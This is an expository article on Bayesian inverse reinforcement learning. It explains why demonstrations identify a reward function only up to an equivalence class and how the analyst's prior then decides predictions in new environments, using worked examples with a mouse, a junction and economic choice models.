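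The 2007 paper's posterior mistakenly treats the denominator in the formula for π as a constant, even though it depends on the reward. Under that posterior, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward would raise every Q by 10 and multiply the posterior density by e¹⁰ for each observed action, whatever the expert did. The rest of this section keeps the denominator, which removes this effect.

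### Deriving the equivalence class

The derivation is simplest for a slightly different demonstrator, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. At each step this agent values its reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is larger the more evenly it spreads its choices. The best policy for such an entropy-regularized agent is again Boltzmann-rational, but its values include the entropy it expects to collect later. They satisfy

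V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

The denominator in the formula for π is therefore exp(βV(s)), and π(a | s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Taking logarithms, writing out Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Any reward function that produces the policy π must have this form, with V as its value function. The converse is also true. If we choose any number V(s) for each state and define R by the formula, then Q(s, a) is (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s). Putting this into the equation for V gives back V(s), because the action probabilities add up to 1, so the chosen numbers solve the equation. Cao and colleagues prove that it has only one solution: if the largest difference between two solutions were d, discounting would make it at most γd, so d must be zero. The chosen numbers are therefore the values for this R, and π is the best policy for it, so we learn nothing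 about V from observing π.

The smallest example has one state and three actions, each leading back to that state. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and suppose the demonstrator picks the actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula reduces to R(a) = log π(a) + 0.1V. With V = 0, the rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. With V = 10, they are 0.49, −0.20 and −1.30. Changing V adds the same constant to all three rewards, so the differences between successive rewards, 0.69 and 1.10, are the same throughout the class.

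In general there are |S| × |A| rewards, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policy supplies |A| − 1 free probabilities per state, since they must add up to 1. That leaves |S| dimensions undetermined, one for each V(s). If β is also unknown, there is one more. The demonstrator above could have had β = 2 and rewards of −0.26, −0.60 and −1.15, plus a constant. (The exception is an agent that picks all actions equally often everywhere, for which changing β adds nothing new.)

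*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite lists of states and actions to very general spaces. In those spaces, the demonstrations also do not determine the reward for choices the demonstrator has zero probability of making.

### Two rooms and three explanations

With only one state, the ambiguity is a constant that affects no decision, but two states are enough to allow very different accounts of what the mouse wants. Suppose the mouse stays in room A on 80 per cent of occasions and in room B on 50 per cent, again with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The first three columns in the table each give a reward function from the equivalence class.

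| Action | V = 0 in both rooms | V = 0 in A, 10 in B | V = 10 in A, 0 in B | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Switch from A to B | −1.61 | −10.61 | 8.39 | −0.36 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0.09 |
| Switch from B to A | −0.69 | 9.31 | −9.69 | −0.33 |

In the second column, the mouse finds going from A to B very unpleasant and coming back very rewarding. In the third, it enjoys leaving A and hates returning. The behaviour is the same because future rewards offset the differences in immediate reward. In the second column, the mouse loses 10.61 by going to B but arrives in a room with a value of 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the net is −1.61, as in the first column.

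The last column gives the means of the limiting posterior when the four rewards have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior standard deviations are 0.50 for the two rewards for staying and 0.87 for the two for switching. Observing the mouse reduces the sum of the four variances from 4 to 2, because the data fix two dimensions of the reward and the other two still depend on the prior.

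Researchers often select one member of the class instead. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume that V is constant, as in the first column, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is myopic. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a member by least squares and proves how accurately a finite number of demonstrations determines it. Such guarantees apply to the selected member, which may be far from the true reward. In Bayesian terms, the selection rule works like a dogmatic conditional prior, as setting y = 3x did in the sum example.

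One could also restrict the reward function to depend only on the state, as Ramachandran and Amir do, partly to avoid overfitting. In the mouse's cage, this would leave only a constant undetermined. But it would also imply that the mouse cares only about which room it will be in next, so it should choose A with the same probability from either room. This mouse chooses A 80 per cent of the time from A and 50 per cent of the time from B, so the restriction is false. If rewards may also depend on the action, no such test exists, because every policy that gives all actions positive probability fits the model for any β.

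### The 2007 likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator uses optimal values, without the entropy term. V(s) is then simply the highest Q(s, a), and the most frequent action is the best one. Dividing each action's probability by that of the most frequent action gives exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), so

R(s, a) = (1/β) log[π(a | s) / max π(b | s)] + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where the maximum is over actions b. Whatever numbers we choose for V, the best action's Q is equal to V(s), as it should be. So V is again arbitrary, and |S| dimensions are free. The unidentified directions are also the same as before.

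The two classes are parallel, like two lines with the same slope, but they are generally not the same set. For the mouse with V = 0, the 2007 formula gives a reward of −1.39 for switching from A to B and zero for everything else. An entropy-regularized mouse with those rewards would stay in A 69 per cent of the time and in B 64 per cent, instead of 80 and 50.

An analyst therefore has to choose a behavioural model before the class is defined. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the analyst uses the 2007 model with the wrong β, the inferred reward is only multiplied by a positive constant, so it still ranks all policies correctly. They prove that this is the only error in the behavioural model for which a correct ranking is guaranteed. An analyst who applies the 2007 model to an entropy-regularized demonstrator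 has no such guarantee, even with unlimited data.

### A demonstrator who never errs

A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one. If the agent in the one-state example always picks the first action, we learn only that the first reward is at least as high as the other two. The Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes also show how much higher it is, because the agent makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward.

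Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out the general case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For a fixed policy, the values are linear in the rewards, so the condition that no other action beats the chosen one is a set of linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them with equality, whatever the policy. An agent with that reward is indifferent between all actions, so it could behave in any way the analyst observes. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this remains true however many different environments the analyst watches the agent in. By contrast, a Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward would choose each action equally often, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rule out zero reward.

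If an agent always acts optimally, observing its choices only truncates a Bayesian's prior to the reward functions under which those choices are optimal. Suppose the three rewards have independent uniform priors between 0 and 1. After the agent picks the first action, the posterior mean is 0.75 for that action's reward and 0.375 for each of the others. Observing the same choice a million more times does not change these means.

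This continuous prior gives zero probability to complete indifference. An analyst who gives it a probability of, say, 10 per cent has to decide how an indifferent agent would behave. If the agent would choose at random each time, every repetition of its first choice divides the odds on indifference by three, but if it would stick with its first choice out of habit, repetition doesn't change the odds.

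Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's non-Bayesian algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and the analyst knows the whole policy.

### Which rewards other kinds of evidence can separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) covers these cases in one scheme. It treats each source of data as a function of the reward and identifies the changes to the reward that leave the function's output the same. Those changes describe the equivalence class exactly, so one can compare sources by comparing their classes.

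They also let the reward depend on the next state, as R(s, a, s′), which adds an ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. If an action leads to one of two states at random, raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for the other has no effect on behaviour as long as the average stays the same. S′-redistribution also lets the reward for impossible transitions take any value. The mouse now has eight rewards, and four of them are for impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay in A and ending up in B. Two more dimensions are free because V is arbitrary, so the mouse's behaviour still fixes only two of the eight.

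The freedom in V is known as potential shaping, which Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Setting Φ = −V and averaging over s′ gives the last two terms of the formula for the equivalence class.

| Evidence, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, in either version | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
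| Sequences of states and actions from such a demonstrator | the same, and any change to transitions that cannot be reached from the starting states |
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator who sometimes takes every optimal action | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noisy comparisons between whole histories from a starting state | potential shaping with Φ equal at all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions |

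Under the condition in the third row, an indifferent agent would take each action some of the time, so a demonstrator who always takes the same one can't have a reward of zero everywhere. The analyst gets this extra information by assuming how the agent breaks ties, which an optimal agent's reward does not determine.

In the last two rows, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its total discounted reward. Such comparisons can distinguish the mouse's first two reward functions if we replace the mouse with a person who has the same rewards. Asked to compare one minute of staying in A with one switch from A to B, this person would have an 80 per cent chance of preferring to stay under the first function and a 99.997 per cent chance under the second. The comparison provides this extra information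 because we assume that the person judges only that minute and ignores the later consequences of being in room B. Someone who considered those consequences would have an 80 per cent chance of preferring to stay under either function, so their answers would not distinguish the two.

Skalse and colleagues find that noise also makes comparisons more informative. Comparisons without errors show only which piece of behaviour has the higher total reward, while the frequency of errors in noisy comparisons also indicates by how much. This requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly and enough repetitions to measure their frequency.

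How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to do with the reward. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the ambiguity does no harm when predicting or improving behaviour in the same environment. Potential shaping changes the total discounted reward of every policy by the same amount, because the terms in V cancel from one step to the next until only the value at the starting state remains. For a mouse that starts in A, every policy's total reward is 10 higher under the third column of the earlier table than under the first. All members of the class therefore rank all policies alike, and the conditional prior does not affect which policy the analyst should choose. The optimal demonstrator in the third row of the last table reveals which policies are best but usually not how the others rank. For example, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for three actions lead to the same behaviour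 as rewards of 3, 1 and 2. According to Skalse and Abate, both results require the transition probabilities and the discount factor to be the ones under which the demonstrator acted.

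## What the prior decides when the environment changes

People often infer a reward function in one environment to use it in another. An engineer may learn one in a simulator and then use it to train a robot in the real world. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives an example from finance. An economist can't predict how a tax on trades would change investors' behaviour without knowing what the investors want.

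With unlimited demonstrations from one environment, the posterior for the reward is the conditional prior on a single equivalence class of rewards. This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because the ranking of policies is the same under every reward in the class. In a new environment, the best action can differ from one reward in the class to another, and the analyst's choice then depends on the conditional prior.

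### Swapped destinations

Suppose a demonstrator starts at a junction. Going left leads to A, going right leads to B, and the episode ends there. Let x be the reward for going right minus the reward for going left, whatever the destination, and let y be the reward at B minus the reward at A. With no discounting (γ = 1), going right is worth x + y more than going left. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it goes right with odds of exp(x + y) to 1. If we watch for long enough and see it go right 88 per cent of the time, we learn that x + y = log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

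This is the sum example again, with x + y = 2. The agent may prefer B to A and not care which way it walks (x = 0, y = 2), or it may like going right and not care where it ends up (x = 2, y = 0). In both cases right is worth 2 more than left, so someone choosing for the agent at this junction doesn't need to know which explanation is true.

Suppose someone swaps the destinations, so that right leads to A and left to B. The value of right minus the value of left is then x − y, which is −2 under the first explanation and 2 under the second. Anna's priors for x and y have variances 1 and 4, as before, and Ben's have variances 4 and 1. Once they know that the sum is 2, Anna's posterior for x − y has mean −1.2 and variance 3.2, so she gives right a 25 per cent chance of being better. Ben's has mean 1.2 and the same variance, so he gives it a 75 per cent chance. More demonstrations from the original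 junction would only confirm that the sum is 2, so they would never narrow this gap.

Neither prior is absurd. Anna expects agents to care mostly about where they end up, and Ben expects them to care mostly about how they get there.

### What the posterior reports

| With x + y = 2 | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior means of x and y | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| 90% credible interval for x | −1.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
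| Advantage of right, original junction | exactly 2 | exactly 2 |
| Advantage of right, swapped junction: mean | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Advantage of right, swapped junction: 90% credible interval | −4.1 to 1.7 | −1.7 to 4.1 |

An analyst who wants the highest expected reward should choose the action that is best under the posterior mean. Anna would therefore send the agent left at the swapped junction, and Ben would send it right. Compared with acting on the true reward, going left loses an average of 0.27 under Anna's posterior and 1.47 under Ben's. A reader given only Anna's posterior mean would see a definite recommendation to go left and would not learn that the demonstrations are equally compatible with going right.

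A 90 per cent credible set of reward functions is more informative. It is a segment of the line x + y = 2, and for both analysts it includes some rewards that favour going right at the swapped junction and some that favour going left. But the conditional prior still determines where on the line the segment lies. If we allow every conditional prior on this line, the probability that going right is better can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

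A limit on x that both analysts accept could settle the question. Because the sum is 2, left is better at the swapped junction whenever x is below 1. If the two paths are so alike that the extra value of going right must be below 1, Anna and Ben must both choose left.

Picking one reward function by some other rule doesn't avoid the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if the reward functions in a class imply different answers to a question, no rule for selecting one of them gives the right answer for every possible true reward. Whichever point on the line an algorithm returns, the true reward could be on the other side of x = 1.

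### Harmless and consequential directions

Some changes to a reward function never affect optimal behaviour, so it does not matter that the prior determines them. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment if and only if one equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They compare these changes to a choice of units.

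Their result assumes that the agent collects rewards forever. If the agent can decide when an episode ends, adding 1 to the reward for every step gives it a reason to prolong the episode. At the junction, every episode has the same length, so adding a constant makes no difference.

If rewards can depend on the whole transition, potential shaping is harmless too. Suppose we add a bonus c whenever the agent arrives at B and subtract c from the reward it collects at B. The total for every route stays the same, even after the swap, because the bonus still goes to whichever action leads to B. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed discount factor, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only changes that preserve an agent's preferences over all probability distributions of histories.

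The consequential direction looks very similar. It adds c to the reward for going right and subtracts c from the reward at B. At the original junction, this has the same effect as shaping, because going right always leads to B. After the swap, the agent still gets the bonus for going right but ends up at A, so x − y rises by 2c. If x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, setting c = 1 changes the best action from left to right.

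The same thing happens when rewards depend only on the state and action. The formula for the equivalence class then contains the average value of the next state, E[V(s′)], which the analyst computes with the transition probabilities of the demonstrator's environment. This gives a fixed number for each action, which stays the same when the action leads to different states in a new environment.

| Change to the reward | When it can alter the best policy |
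|---|---|
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | never |
| Adding a constant to all rewards | if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts |
| Potential shaping of transition rewards | if the discount factor changes |
| Moving reward from a destination to the action that leads there | if the transition probabilities change |
| S′-redistribution | if the transition probabilities change |

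### How large a change matters

Skalse and Abate illustrate the last row with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The average is 1 in both cases, so no one can tell from demonstrations on this floor which reward function the agent has. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, going right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

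Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned on one floor is not guaranteed to be nearly correct on a slightly less slippery one. However small the change in the transition probabilities, every class contains two reward functions that are nearly as far apart as possible in the new environment, by a measure based on how they rank policies, so the true reward can't be close to both. Skalse and colleagues explain this by showing that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ, for any chosen value, some member of the class gives the action that average reward in the new environment. Both results require rewards that depend on the next state. Ruling out such rewards eliminates S′-redistribution, but it doesn't help Anna and Ben, whose example has no such rewards.

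A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can go straight to its goal or make a detour through one intermediate state, and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9. If we add 90 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second, the demonstrator's behaviour stays the same, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.89, the same change raises the value of the detour by 1.

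These are worst cases, and this one needs very large rewards that cancel each other out. A Bayesian can calculate how probable that is. Suppose the rewards for the two steps of the detour and for the direct route have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the demonstrations show that the detour is worth 1 more than the direct route. If the discount factor then falls to 0.5, the direct route has only a 0.5 per cent probability of becoming better. With prior standard deviations of 10, the probability is 40 per cent. The worst-case theorems are therefore too pessimistic for someone with good reason to expect moderate rewards, but the demonstrations don't provide that reason.

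### Demonstrations that overrule the prior

Anna and Ben could settle their disagreement by watching the agent at the swapped junction. Anna expects it to go right about 31 per cent of the time, and Ben expects about 69 per cent. If it goes right 27 per cent of the time, then x − y = log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Since x + y = 2, x is about 0.5 and y is about 1.5. After 100 choices at the swapped junction, the gap between their means for x − y would shrink from 2.4 to about 0.04, and both would be almost certain that left is better.

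Cao and colleagues generalise this to two entropy-regularized demonstrators who share a reward function but act in different environments or have different discount factors. A false reward can survive only if it differs from the true one by a shaping term in each environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in these terms: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. In symbols, the reward is identified up to a constant if

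v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] for every state and action

can hold only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. Here E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in the two environments.

Checking every possible pair of functions is impractical, so Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a calculation. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown value for every state. With two demonstrators, setting their formulas equal gives one linear equation for every state and action, with 2|S| unknown values in total. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves just one dimension undetermined. For three demonstrators the required rank is 3|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random sets of transition probabilities, with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held for all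 of them. This suggests that when the condition fails, the cause is usually some special structure in the environment.

When only the discount factor differs, the condition fails only if there is some non-constant function of the state whose expected value at the next step is, in every state, the same for all actions. The mouse's cage has no such function, because staying and switching always lead to different rooms. Also observing a second, less patient mouse with the same reward function would therefore identify the reward up to a constant. The table shows how often the second mouse would stay in each room under the three explanations that fit the first mouse's behaviour equally well.

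| Explanation of the first mouse's behaviour | γ = 0.9: stays in A, stays in B | γ = 0.5: stays in A, stays in B |
|---|---|---|
| V = 0 in both rooms | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| V = 0 in A, 10 in B | 80%, 50% | 99.6%, 1.4% |
| V = 10 in A, 0 in B | 80%, 50% | 4.5%, 98.8% |

Under the second explanation, only the reward for returning to A makes a trip to B worthwhile. The impatient mouse cares much less about that later reward, so it hardly ever leaves A.

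### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can design environments freely. The agent always acts optimally, and its rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between staying in one state forever and moving to another. A single environment can test many pairs of states at once. With d states, a knockout tournament therefore finds the best state in about log₂ d environments, and a second tournament finds the worst.

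In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best one. The experimenter adjusts the odds each time, halving the range of possible rewards for each state. With 1,000 states, the whole procedure takes about 27 environments to measure each reward to within one per cent of the range from worst to best.

Real experimenters have fewer options. They may be able to move the walls of a maze, but not carry an animal instantly from one corner to another. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose that each step use the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the prior probability of the rewards not yet ruled out. The prior influences which experiment comes next, but it can't restore a reward that an experiment has ruled out. Amin and Singh simulated mazes with 100 squares and rewards between 0 and 10. The best estimate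 they obtained from any single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

### What several environments leave open

Even when the rank condition holds, the constant remains undetermined. If the analyst doesn't know β, the scale does too.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward when part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the state includes the weather. Adding any amount to the agent's reward on rainy days affects all its options equally, so its behaviour never shows how much it dislikes rain. This is harmless wherever the agent can't influence the weather it experiences, but it would matter if the agent could move to a drier town.

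Finding the optimal policy in a new environment often doesn't require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward compatible with demonstrations in some environments leads to the optimal entropy-regularized policy in a new one. This happens exactly when demonstrations in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. So whenever the conditional prior affects that policy, demonstrations in the new environment would provide evidence to correct the prior.

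They tested this on a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model has 400 states, and the matrix for two firms facing different amounts of fluctuation had rank 552, far short of the 799 required. Even so, any reward compatible with both firms' behaviour predicted behaviour correctly in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), they could identify it exactly from the two firms. That assumption is a dogmatic conditional prior, though it has a basis in economic theory.

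A reward can also satisfy the rank condition but be very weakly identified. Suppose the second junction is like the first, except that each path leads to the wrong destination 1 per cent of the time. Choices there reveal x + 0.98y, which together with x + y determines both numbers. But the two measurements differ by only 0.02y, so any error in that difference is multiplied by 50 in the estimate of y. After 10,000 choices at each junction, Anna's conditional prior would still have about six times the weight of the data in her estimate of y. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading, and they give a margin by which the condition must hold when an analyst has only estimates of those probabilities.

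### If the model of the demonstrator is wrong

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows exactly how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. Real people may discount the future in other ways or avoid risk, and the standard models allow for neither. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to demonstrators who maximise reward plus a function other than entropy, but the analyst still has to know that function.

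In the demonstrator's own environment, the 2007 Boltzmann model is robust to many errors of this kind. Skalse and Abate prove that it still leads to the best policy if the demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability and takes the best one most often. But even a slight error in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor removes this guarantee, whatever environment the analyst uses the reward in.

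Combining environments also makes the model's exact form more important, because the analyst needs to know by how much one action beats another. Suppose the true values are x = −0.5 and y = 1.5, so that right is better at the original junction and left is better at the swapped one. The agent makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time at the original junction, which it knows well, but only 80 per cent of the time at the unfamiliar swapped one. An analyst who assumes β = 1 at both concludes that x + y = 2.9 and x − y = −1.4, which makes x about 0.8. These estimates give the correct best action at both junctions, but at a third junction, where both paths lead to the same place, only x matters, and the analyst would wrongly send the agent right.

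Extra data can make the answer worse. Let x be 0.5 and y be 1.5 again, so left is better at the swapped junction, but suppose the agent hasn't noticed the swap and keeps going right 88 per cent of the time. The analyst infers that x − y = 2, so x = 2 and y = 0. Anna and Ben both become almost certain of the wrong answer, although Anna had given the correct one a probability of 75 per cent.

If they allow that the agent may not know about the swap, its choices fit two explanations, and their conclusion again depends on a prior, this time about what the agent knows. Skalse and Abate cite a related result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that an algorithm that prefers simplicity and learns both the reward and the model of the demonstrator from the same behaviour always has degenerate solutions.

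Additional environments can expose some of these errors. At the third junction, the analyst who had inferred that x = 0.8 would expect the agent to go right 69 per cent of the time, and would have reason to doubt the model if it mostly went left. But the third junction would not expose the agent that overlooks changes. If that agent still believes that the paths lead to A and B, it goes right 88 per cent of the time there too, as would an agent with x = 2 and y = 0, which likes going right. A clear sign showing where each path leads would distinguish the two agents, because only the unaware one would change its behaviour after reading it.

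## How published studies of reward inference handle the prior

When researchers report that demonstrations have reduced the ambiguity about a reward function, the identified set may have shrunk, or only the posterior may have. The study's design usually shows which, because the set shrinks only if the researchers add another kind of evidence, such as behaviour in a second environment, or a stronger assumption. To find out how much the result depends on the conditional prior, they have to repeat the analysis with a different one while keeping the same prior over policies.

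### Checking a posterior against known rewards

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. They drew the true rewards from normal distributions and simulated two imperfect agents. One learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. They used a uniform prior and a Markov chain sampler, which moves across a grid of reward functions and visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their reward estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies.

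They also checked the whole posterior in a process with 16 states. They plotted draws from the posterior beside the generated reward functions that had led the expert to the same trajectory, and the two clouds of points looked alike. This is a good test of the sampler, but it can't show that the demonstrations identified the reward. If the researchers had generated the rewards from another distribution and used that as the prior, a correct sampler would have matched the new cloud just as well.

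In another experiment, Ramachandran and Amir did vary the prior. They generated adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. Similar states often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. They expressed this with an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets that links neighbouring states. They then compared its errors with those of uniform and normal priors. The comparison measures how well each prior suits these games. An analyst watching a single real agent can't make this comparison, because the true reward is unknown.

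The 2007 sampler needs the best policy for every reward function it considers, which is impractical when finding one policy takes hours. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) instead train two neural networks together. One gives a mean and a variance for each reward, and the other gives action values that predict the demonstrator's choices. A constraint keeps their outputs consistent. The prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and variance one. They chose it for simplicity and say other priors can replace it.

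In tests on medical records and standard control simulations, the method's policies were reportedly competitive with those of methods designed only to imitate. But good imitation is not evidence about the conditional prior, because every reward function in the equivalence class predicts the same behaviour in the demonstrator's environment. For the medical records, there is also no known reward to compare with the posterior.

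Chan and van der Schaar suggest using the posterior's uncertainty to find states that the demonstrations don't cover. That is useful, but uncertainty can also remain in states that the demonstrator visits constantly, as it did in both of the mouse's rooms.

### The same demonstrations under two priors

Algorithms that return a single reward function can have an implicit prior. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim proved that five earlier algorithms are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under some likelihood and prior. The prior is uniform for four of them, including one of Ng and Russell's algorithms and the maximum-entropy method, and normal for the fifth, maximum margin planning.

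Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward to the posterior mean, and give an example with five states in a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other sends it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is always to choose the first action. The analyst sees the best action in every state and must infer the rewards at the two ends. Even with normal priors centred on the true values, the best policy for the posterior mean keeps the agent at the left end once it is there. The most probable reward gives the correct policy.

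This failure comes from weak evidence rather than an unidentified direction. The rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of them does too. The posterior mean can fall outside this set only because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator sometimes errs, and after only a few observed actions, much of the probability remains on rewards under which this demonstrator did err. Enough further demonstrations would bring the mean into the set, but they would not fix the corresponding weakness of the most probable reward, whose position along an unidentified direction is the peak of the conditional prior. If that prior is flat, it has no peak, and the result can depend on where the search started.

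Choi and Kim's main experiment shows how much the prior can matter. An agent moves around a square grid, and its moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. The grid is divided into blocks, each with one unknown reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The data are ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. Choi and Kim ran their method once with a uniform prior and once with the normal distribution that generated the rewards. In the table, the error is the distance between the estimated and true rewards, and the loss is the value lost by following the inferred policy.

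| Grid and number of unknown rewards | Error, uniform prior | Error, true prior | Loss, uniform prior | Loss, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 rewards | 4.45 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 rewards | 8.46 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 24 × 24, 576 rewards | 13.87 | 2.40 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 32 × 32, 1,024 rewards | 18.21 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.87 |

With 36 rewards, changing the prior reduced the error by four fifths but hardly affected the policy. In the larger grids, the true prior also improved the policy, presumably because 500 steps are too few to determine the best action in every square.

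The demonstrations may have contributed very little to the accuracy of the rewards. An analyst who ignored them and guessed zero for every reward would have an error of about the standard deviation of the rewards times the square root of their number. Choi and Kim give the variance as 0.1, which makes this error 7.6 for 576 rewards and 10.1 for 1,024. If 0.1 was actually the standard deviation, the errors would be 2.4 and 3.2, almost exactly those in the table. This second reading seems more likely, because the first implies that the demonstrations removed two thirds of the error in the last row. That is hard to believe when each square has its own reward and 500 steps can cover fewer than half of the squares. The errors under the uniform prior are also close to those from picking rewards at random between −1 and 1, which would be about 14 and 19.

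Choi and Kim measured the loss in the grid where the demonstrations took place. A grid with different movement probabilities would have been a harder test, because the conditional prior can change which policy looks best there.

### Predicting behaviour after a price change

Economists infer utilities from behaviour to predict the effect of new policies. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2023) studies decision processes in which each option's utility includes a random shock that the agent sees and the economist doesn't. If the shocks follow the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the agent's choice probabilities are the same as those of an entropy-regularized agent with β = 1. In most applied work, economists assume this distribution because it simplifies the calculations.

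Norets and Shimizu treat the distribution of the shocks as unknown. Many combinations of utilities and shock distributions then give the same choice probabilities, so the identified set is larger than when the distribution is assumed to be known. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the combinations that fit the true choice probabilities. Within this set, the posterior approaches the conditional prior, whose shape they find difficult to work out.

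Norets and Shimizu first tried the method on a well-known model of a manager who decides when to replace a bus engine, because a separate algorithm can compute the identified set for this model. They used the exact choice probabilities as data, giving them the weight of either three or ten observations at each of 90 mileage levels. The posterior draws were more concentrated on the identified set with ten observations than with three. Plotting the prior draws, the posterior draws and the identified set together shows which values the data excluded. The prior draws were unevenly spread, and Norets and Shimizu remark that it is hard to find a prior on the shocks that makes the utilities uniform.

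Their larger application concerns sick employees who decide each period whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. They simulated 100 people with illnesses lasting up to eight periods, using shocks that do not follow the extreme value distribution. These people average 1.49 doctor visits at the current price and would average 2.31 if visits were free. The conventional model's 95 per cent confidence interval for average visits at the current price, 1.15 to 1.55, includes the true value, but its interval for free visits, 1.46 to 1.94, is far too low.

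An appendix repeats the Bayesian analysis under two other priors. One has larger variances for the shocks' locations and for the effect of money on utility, and the other uses mixtures of normal distributions for the shocks.

| Prior | Current price: 95% credible interval | Free visits: 95% credible interval | Free visits: 95% interval for the identified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.17 to 1.58 | 1.28 to 2.18 | 1.10 to 3.99 |
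| Larger variances | 1.16 to 1.58 | 1.18 to 2.28 | 1.13 to 4.97 |
| Mixtures | 1.16 to 1.57 | 1.16 to 3.04 | 1.08 to 5.16 |

The prior makes almost no difference at the current price. For free visits, the credible interval under the mixtures is twice as long as in the main analysis, and it is the only one of the three that contains the true value. Changing these priors also changes the implied prior for the choice probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conditional prior. But the nearly identical intervals for the current price suggest that the posterior for the choice probabilities changed little.

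Norets and Shimizu conclude that moderate changes in the prior do not substantively affect their results. This is fair if the aim is to show that the conventional model is overconfident. But the differences would matter to an insurer who wants to know the cost of free visits, because the upper end of the credible interval is about 2.2 visits in the main analysis and about 3 with the mixtures.

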